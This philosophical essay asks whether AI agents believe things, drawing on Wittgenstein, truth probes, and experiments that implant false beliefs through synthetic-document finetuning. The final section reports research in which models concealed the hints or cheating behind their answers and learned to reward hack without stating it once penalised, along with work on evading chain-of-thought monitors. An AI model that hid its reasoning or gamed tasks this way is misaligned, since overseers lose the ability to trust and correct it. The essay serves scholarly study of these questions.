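If the first premise describes the people who use the word, it is plainly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. "Poisonous" has its use among creatures that cook, eat and warn their children, and it applies to mushrooms, which do none of these things. The argument needs the stronger premise that "believes" applies only to things that share the way of living in which people use it. Wittgenstein's dog is a difficulty for this premise, because it has never said that anyone believes anything. A defender might reply that dogs share our lives, since they live in our houses and come when we call.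 But a crow that has never met a human being can believe there is a nut under a stone, and it shares even less of our way of living than the museum agent does.

There is also a moral reason to reject the stronger premise, if sharing a way of living means that other people treat you as a member. Nyiri discusses remarks in which Wittgenstein says that people with intellectual disabilities may strike us as talking more automatically than we do. Nyiri takes the underlying reason to be sociological, namely that we don't treat them as full members of the community. But a man whose whole village refuses to speak to him still believes that his dinner is in the oven, so belief can't depend on such treatment. Taking part must therefore depend on what someone can do, not on whether others accept them. This also counts against using Fenoglio's point about who is answerable for a statement as a test for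 belief.

A more careful version of the argument concerns only beliefs that need language. On this version, an agent must have mastered the word "Monday" or an equivalent to believe that the museum is closed on Mondays, and to master it the agent must take part in the practice of dividing time into weeks and keeping appointments. The crow and the dog are not counterexamples, since they don't have beliefs about Mondays. Whether an agent can have such a belief then depends on whether it takes part in the practice.

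The answer depends partly on what a form of life is. Some commentators think Wittgenstein meant something biological, a single human form of life that reflects the nature of our species. On that reading, no program shares it, but the objector still has to explain why only our species could have beliefs about Mondays. Hacker rejects this reading and argues that forms of life are cultural, and that there are many of them, differing with language, education and interests. He also thinks that nothing settles in general where one form of life ends and another begins. Whether the Elizabethans shared ours, or whether bilingual people share two, can be answered, he says, only for a particular context and purpose.

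If so, "language models do not share our form of life" isn't a definite claim until we specify which activity they are supposed to be left out of. A model doesn't share meals or funerals with us, but it does take part, more or less fully, in booking tickets. Wittgenstein discusses a similar vagueness in a manuscript passage on when a child first pretends. As Hacker explains, he compares this with a row of dots that starts close together and becomes more widely spaced, so that no dot is the last of the close ones. We have to watch the child for some time before we can say that she is pretending, and there is no exact moment at which she started.

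AI agents at work provide clearer evidence than general comparisons with human life. Suppose a coding agent submits a change to a program, and a reviewer rejects it because one function has a misleading name. The agent renames the function, finds two others with the same fault and avoids such names in the next file. It made a mistake by the team's standards and then changed what it did, which is much how a new human employee would show that she was learning the team's practice. The agent may forget the lesson in another conversation unless someone gives it a file to keep notes in, and it doesn't worry about losing its job. These differences limit how fully it takes part, but it is hard to see why they should prevent it from believing that the function had a misleading name.

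Researchers have also studied conventions that models develop among themselves. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired models within groups of 24 to 200. Each member of a pair chose a name from a list. The two gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't, and each had a record of only its own recent rounds. Nobody told them which name to choose, but whole groups settled on one. A small number of models that always chose another name could later overturn the convention.

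These models corrected their choices based on what others did, without a person judging each round. This is some evidence against the view that only people can maintain a standard in a group. But the names in the experiment didn't refer to anything, and the models only matched them. Wittgenstein's builders agree on "slab" because they have a wall to build. A convention would be closer to a language-game if agents used it to divide up a job and a wrong signal spoiled the work. Even then, the practice might be the agents' own rather than one they share with us.

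The careful version of the argument is therefore weak against an agent that books tickets, keeps to dates and corrects its mistakes, but stronger against a network that has only been pretrained and merely continues text about appointments. It would also be stronger for beliefs that make sense only within a fuller human life. An agent could pass many tests on the doctrine of the Last Judgement, but it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to live in fear of that judgement.

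### Shanahan's case for restraint

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, first released in 2022, Murray Shanahan uses considerations like these to recommend caution. He points out that when we ask a model to complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. He also distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Unlike people, a network that only predicts text does not learn language in a community with which it shares a world.

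Shanahan argues that nothing can count as a belief about the world we share unless the system can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. He applies this requirement to the bare model, which he distinguishes from a larger system that includes the model and can consult sources or control a robot. He advises us to keep reminding ourselves how these systems work before we apply words like "knows" and "believes" to them, because those words create expectations that the systems may not meet.

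This is good advice about a bare network, which cannot check anything. By Shanahan's own standard, the museum agent has a much better claim to belief, if we attribute the belief to the whole system and it responds correctly to a new notice. His contrast between predicting "Burundi" and knowing where Burundi is also needs care, because a system could do both.

In a short 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan says that his project, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, concerns the use and misuse of words, not metaphysics. He rejects the view, which some readers took from his original essay, that a language model is nothing more than a predictor of words. He had already allowed at the end of that essay that we may need to live with these systems for a long time before we learn how best to talk about them. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, he imagines a community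 that has done so. His restraint was therefore provisional, and depended on what the systems could do and how people lived with them.

### Whether talk could make it true

In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Nyiri, who first gave his argument as a lecture in 1988, expects a similar change if computers come to do things that require intelligence in people, and if people's attitudes and behaviour towards them change accordingly. He quotes Otto Neumaier's view that Wittgenstein allows for the possibility of artificial intelligence, but only after "a radical change in our form of life".

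As early evidence, Nyiri cites Sherry Turkle's 1984 study of children who had grown up with computers. Young children sometimes thought of the machines as sort of alive. Older ones said that computers think but do not feel, and they separated being conscious from being alive more sharply than their parents did. Stuart Shanker had worried that if people came to call mechanical operations "thinking", they might end up denying that humans are autonomous. Nyiri replies that Turkle's older children instead drew finer distinctions.

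If nearly everyone came to say that agents believe things, we would have to ask whether they had changed the meaning of the word. If people began to use "believes" for any system that stores a sentence and repeats it, "The timetable believes that the train leaves at ten" would be true, but nobody would have discovered anything about timetables. We would need a new word to ask whether a system believes something in the old sense. Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will drop the asterisk from "belief*" raises the same problem, though "belief*" requires much more than storing a sentence.

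If the meaning has not changed, widespread agreement does not make the attribution true. Wittgenstein distinguishes agreement in language from agreement in opinions (§241). People have to agree on how to measure before anyone can be right or wrong about the length of a table, but they can all misread the ruler. Likewise, a shared use of "believes" makes it possible to say something true or false about the museum agent. Everyone in a city could think the agent believes the museum is closed, and be wrong because the agent was only following an instruction to assume so.

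A third possibility, between a new meaning and a mistake, is that people extend the old word to a new case because the old reasons for using it apply there. They did this when they first spoke of talking to a friend by telephone, although until then talking to a friend had mostly meant being within earshot. The extension kept the important standards, since people could still mishear, interrupt or lie to each other. Extending "believes" to agents would be reasonable on similar grounds if people continued to correct one another's attributions as they do with human beings. A traveller who says of an agent "it thinks the museum is closed" should be willing to take this back when she learns about the instruction, and to say that the agent has changed its mind when it reads the new notice and rebooks.

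People already know how to make such corrections for beliefs about opening hours, but they know much less about how to make them for hope. If the agent signs off with "I hope you enjoy the museum", few users could say what would show that it had no such hope.

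## Whether looking inside the system settles the matter

If we can't always tell from an agent's behaviour what it believes, or whether it believes anything, we could examine the network instead. On this approach, a belief is an internal representation defined by its role in what the agent does. The museum agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays if something in its activations marks that claim as true, and that mark helps determine what the agent writes and which tickets it buys. An observer who knew where to look could then find the belief before the agent had said or done anything about Mondays.

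*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives practical reasons for looking inside the system. We can find out how confident a human forecaster is by paying her for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers with access to a network can read every number in it, alter any of them, and restart it from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind models that only produce text. Agents now plan, search and spend money, which provides more behavioural evidence than they supposed, but access to the network still has the same advantages.

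### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small, separate model that takes some of a network's activations and tries to predict a property of the text that the network is processing. Researchers usually build and test a truth probe in five steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one.
2. They feed each statement to the network and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. This gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, **h**.
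3. They fit a list of weights **w** and a number *b* so that a simple formula gives a high probability for the true statements and a low one for the false ones.
4. They test the probe on statements it has not encountered, preferably on other subjects and in other forms.
5. They change the activations in the direction that the probe has found, and see whether the network's answers change.

The formula is usually

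P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)),

where **w** · **h** means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose that a network had only two activations, and that fitting gave them weights of 2 and −1, with *b* = 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 0.5 scores 2.5, so the probe gives it a probability of about 0.92. One with activations 0.2 and 1.4 scores −1, which gives about 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies it as true.

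The probe never receives the text, so it can succeed only if the activations carry information that separates the true statements from the false ones. But the network might carry this information without using it, which is why the fifth step matters. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an example from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves and found that probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on a certain square became a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. A similar experiment on the museum agent would reverse the mark on "the museum is closed on Mondays" and check whether the agent booked Monday.

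### Four conditions and the probes that failed them

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, extends to combinations such as "A and B", and does not change when someone rewords a claim without changing its meaning.
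- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the network relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, to produce its output.

The conditions came out of the failures of earlier probes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

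Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests part of the explanation. In a simplified version of their account, a statement shifts the activations by

*s***g** + *sn***q**,

where *s* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** tracks truth in general, while **q** reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction **g** + **q**. A true negated statement shifts the activations by **g** − **q**, so if **g** and **q** are at right angles, its score on the probe is |**g**|² − |**q**|². When the two have the same length, the score is zero and the probe can only guess. This can't be the whole story, because Azaria and Mitchell's method still failed when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

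Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels altogether, by relying on coherence. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*₁ and *p*₂, made this penalty small:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. But many properties other than truth belong to exactly one member of each pair, such as being what most people in the West believe. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for truth, because a probe that swaps true and false does just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable with negations.

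Marks and Tegmark found evidence against uniformity, since the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later work has met many of the early worries. Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth, and that researchers can make a model treat a true statement as false by changing that structure. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

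A failure of uniformity would be weak evidence against belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation useful to researchers, and they grant that a model with a piecemeal way of tracking the truth would have beliefs in some sense. Use is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by belief, but it is harder to test. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry, and switches to a newspaper when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood. The switch is evidence of use. But a model that wanted to mislead the user would also rely on knowing what umbrellas do, and would give different advice. To say which effects a belief ought to have, we need to know what the system is trying to do, so the problem about desire also arises when we look inside the network.

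### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined probes with behavioural tests. They tried to make models believe false claims and then measured how deep the resulting beliefs were, meaning how far an implanted claim behaved like something the model had learned in ordinary pretraining. Most of the experiments used a model called Llama 3.3 70B and 24 claims of four kinds:

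- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

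The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used whichever worked best. For mechanistic editing, they changed selected weights to replace one association with another. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

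The behavioural tests checked whether a model applied the claim and kept to it under pressure. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Then they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

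Prompted models and document-trained models both applied the claims widely, while edited models mostly did not. Under pressure, prompted models often abandoned the claims, but document-trained models kept most of them, apart from some egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Some beliefs were inconsistent across tasks. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

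The researchers then trained a standard truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to each implanted claim and to the fact it replaced. In both prompted and document-trained models, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. It therefore gave similar results for claims that models defended and claims that they dropped when challenged.

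Results from a stricter probe conflicted with behaviour in the opposite direction. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the remaining one. The probe separated most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, including subtle ones of the kind that the larger model had defended under pressure. It failed on all the document-implanted claims about recent events and on three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may still believe a claim that a probe can distinguish from truths. The probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text seems, and the invented documents used words like "surprising" unusually often.

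The two kinds of evidence agreed only in part. Where the standard probe and the behaviour of prompted models conflicted, Slocum and colleagues went by behaviour and concluded that the models did not genuinely believe the claims. Their robustness tests also have a weakness, because a reasonable believer gives up a false claim when given a sound argument against it. When a model defends baking at 450°F through four turns of argument, this shows that the claim is firmly embedded, but not that the model responds well to evidence. Even with the comparison to pretraining, a sceptic can still say that the models believed neither the implanted claims nor anything else.

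The experiments on pretence help separate belief from acceptance. When the researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. When they trained models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the models no longer asserted the claims. Warning in each training document that its contents were false had surprisingly little effect on the plausible claims.

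*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the advantages of both methods. The researchers trained models on invented documents, each paired with a block stating the fact that the document assumed, so that the models might learn to treat as true whatever a later block stated. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave way to repeated push-back more readily than models trained on a single fact.

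### Contents and attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would not give a full account of what a system believes. Chalmers distinguishes finding which concepts are active in a network from finding its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be so. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition it represents, we would not know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is merely supposing it.

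Chalmers proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging, in which a program would read a system's internal states and list its attitudes as they changed. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. He finds that existing methods fall well short. Probes mostly depend on what information a state carries, and building one requires knowing the truth about the subject in advance, which is easy for Othello but hard for most of the world. Causal tracing depends on what a state does. Researchers have used it to find the part of a model that produces "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and edit it to produce "Rome". The edited model advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called".

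On most theories of mental content, what a belief is about also depends on the system's surroundings. If two museums had the same name and opening hours, an agent dealing with one could have the same activations as an agent dealing with the other. To tell which museum each belief was about, we would have to look outside the network, at the website each agent had read. Chalmers allows a log to draw on such facts. He also recommends starting with "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat might have. This lets researchers proceed, but a log of such attitudes would leave open whether the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

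In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory holds that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. The researchers' tool identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the average causal effect of an activation on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers.

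This method could provide useful evidence about belief, particularly if it showed that an agent was ready to say *closed* while writing that the museum was open. But a liar can be ready to say "open" without believing it, so readiness to say something is not the same as taking it to be true. The method also finds only concepts, which leaves Chalmers's questions about propositions and attitudes unanswered. And because it identifies those concepts by their effects on what the model goes on to write, the method itself depends on behaviour.

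### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a system believes unless researchers anchor them in behaviour. They point out that the results depend on which concepts researchers look for. In the Othello network, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might actually be detecting what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe, since these mostly coincide with truth in any usable set of examples.

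Friedman and Duede's main objection is that mere acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. If the museum agent only accepts that the museum is closed on Mondays, without believing it, the representation could still be accurate, cohere with others, appear across many subjects and guide what the agent does. We tell acceptance from belief in people by changing the evidence or the practical stakes, but Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect the difference.

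The standard probe in the implanted-facts study seems to support Friedman and Duede's position, because it did not separate prompted claims from the ones that models went on defending. However, the stricter probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This suggests that networks may represent some claims as suppositions, and a probe trained on many examples of supposing and asserting might learn to tell them apart. Its makers would have to label those examples by looking at the instructions and at how the model behaved when the instructions changed. This reliance on instructions and behaviour fits Friedman and Duede's position more than it refutes it.

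Friedman and Duede draw a comparison from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We need to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before it makes sense to ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, tools, earlier conversation and training, and designing tests that a system without the relevant ability would almost certainly fail. As an example, they describe work by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and watched which utensils they chose. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and choices often shifted.

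Friedman and Duede think that much of this research can go ahead without deciding whether models have beliefs. That may be enough for someone who only has to predict what an agent will do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent believes what it writes. For her, their argument is only a starting point. They accept that internal methods may produce important results, and studying feathers was still worthwhile after people knew that birds fly.

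### Wittgenstein on states and mechanisms

In the *Brown Book*, dictated the year after the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguishes two things that people call states of mind. One is a conscious phenomenon, such as a pain. The other is the state of "a hypothetical mechanism, a mind model" that is supposed to explain what people consciously do and feel, and this is what we mean when we call the ability to solve a mathematical problem a state of mind. He notes that people are sure a special brain state must correspond to knowing a poem by heart, although they know almost nothing about such connections.

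Wittgenstein returns to this in §149 of the *Investigations*. Someone who says that knowing the alphabet is a state of the mind is thinking of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, whose state explains how people show that they know it. He objects that there would then have to be two criteria for the state, one being what the apparatus does and the other its construction, which we would have to find out separately. People who said such things in the 1930s had only the first criterion.

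Researchers can study a language model's mechanism directly, so Wittgenstein's complaint that people assume a mechanism they have never examined doesn't apply to someone with a well-tested probe. But his other point still applies, which is that a discovery about the mechanism bears on belief only if something connects it with what we already call believing. Such a discovery also leaves open whether the system is conscious of anything, because it concerns a state of a mechanism.

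A passage in *Zettel* seems to cast doubt on the whole search for belief inside the system. In §608 Wittgenstein says that no supposition seems more natural to him than that no process in the brain is correlated with thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off from brain processes. He grants that a system of impulses runs from the brain to the speaking mouth or the writing hand, but asks why it should continue further towards the centre. He imagines plants whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant as the parent, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant, so that one could tell what would grow only from the seed's history. In §609 he concludes that it may be impossible to investigate some psychological phenomena physiologically. In §610 he asks why remembering a man's name must have left any trace in the nervous system, and says that if this upsets our idea of causality,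 it is high time that idea was upset.

The extreme version is false of language models. Two copies of a network with the same weights, text and random choices will produce the same words, unless small differences in the hardware's arithmetic change the result. Whatever the museum agent retains about Mondays must be in the weights, in the conversation or in files it can consult. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that everything relevant to the next token has to reach the last layer's activations for the last token, so something there must vary with the answer.

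A weaker version could still be true. The agent's dealings with Mondays might depend on many separate mechanisms, such as one for booking tickets, another for answering questions and another for reading notices, with no single state that we could call the belief. Someone who thinks that a belief is one internal representation would then have to say that the agent has no belief about Mondays, however consistently it behaves. A dispositionalist would say that it has one, and that we have learned how its network produces the pattern of behaviour. Wittgenstein's remarks about believing favour the dispositionalist's answer, because he never makes our use of the word depend on finding such a state.

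### Could a symptom become a criterion?

A truth probe learns from labels that record which statements are true, not which ones the model believes. We can treat it as a probe for belief only if we assume that the model believes most of the true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this assumption to Davidson's principle of charity and say it is safe only for plain, settled matters. We make this assumption about a particular model mostly because the model answers questions on such matters correctly and makes good use of the answers. At the start, then, the probe's reading is a symptom of belief in Wittgenstein's sense, and the criteria are behavioural. Even with Burns and colleagues' method, which seemed to avoid this reliance on behaviour, someone still has to say which end of the scale means true.

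A probe trained on outward criteria can still come to be trusted over them. People first judged thermometers by whether they rose when things felt hotter. They now trust thermometers over touch, as when lukewarm water feels hot to someone who has come in from the snow. This trust grew because thermometers of different designs agreed, and because temperature explained much else, such as when ice melts. People could come to trust truth probes in a similar way if probes built by different methods agreed across subjects and wordings, if they predicted what agents would do in new situations, and if altering the activations changed behaviour as expected. If an agent then kept praising a plan that every such probe marked as hopeless, its engineer might be right to trust the probes.

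Wittgenstein thought that doctors often turn a symptom of a disease into its definition, so he would not have been surprised if a measurement of a system's internal states came to define belief. Current probes are not ready to be used this way. Two probes gave conflicting results on the same kinds of implanted claim, and researchers had to use behaviour and knowledge of the training to work out what the conflict meant.

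Even a much better probe would probably add to the present criteria rather than replace them. Suppose that an agent plans for years around the museum being closed on Mondays, corrects people about it and changes its mind when it reads a new notice, but an excellent probe never finds any sign that the agent represents "the museum is closed on Mondays" as true. We would have more reason to think that the probe had missed something than that the agent had never held the belief. If we insisted on the probe's result, we would be using "believes" to refer to a certain kind of mechanism, and Schwitzgebel's example of Trina and Jordan gives us reason not to do that.

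### Thinking on paper

Written reasoning lies between behaviour and mechanism, because a model produces it as text and then uses it as part of the input for its answer. The *Blue Book* gives a reason to take it seriously as thinking. Wittgenstein says that if thinking is operating with signs, then when we think by writing, we may as well say that the thinking takes place on the paper. He also imagines a man who watches his own brain while he thinks and observes a correlation between two things, perhaps the words he is writing and his brain activity. Wittgenstein says that we could correctly call both expressions of thought, and that it would be better not to ask where the thought itself is.

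When a child does long multiplication on paper, the written figures are the calculation, so changing a digit will change the answer. Other writing only reports or justifies a conclusion already reached, as when a doctor recognises an illness at a glance and afterwards lists the signs that support her diagnosis. An AI system's written reasoning can be of either kind, and researchers call it unfaithful when it misrepresents what produced the answer.

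Chalmers warns that written reasoning is often unfaithful and leaves a good deal out. Several findings from 2025 support him, including the experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the hint that had changed its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the one it had used.

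Faithfulness varies a great deal between models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a leaning towards yes produced the answers and the arguments came afterwards. The pattern appeared in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

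How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They found that when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor that read them, unless it had substantial help. Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model which cheated on coding tasks often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to. When they penalised it heavily for writing this, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

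We can therefore test a piece of written reasoning as we would test the child's sum. Suppose the museum agent writes "the website says closed on Mondays, so Sunday is safer" and then books Sunday. If we change "Mondays" to "Sundays" before it continues, and it books Monday, the sentence helped determine the booking. If it books Sunday whichever day we write, the sentence is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Even a sentence that helps determine the booking might record an assumption the user asked the agent to make, rather than a belief.
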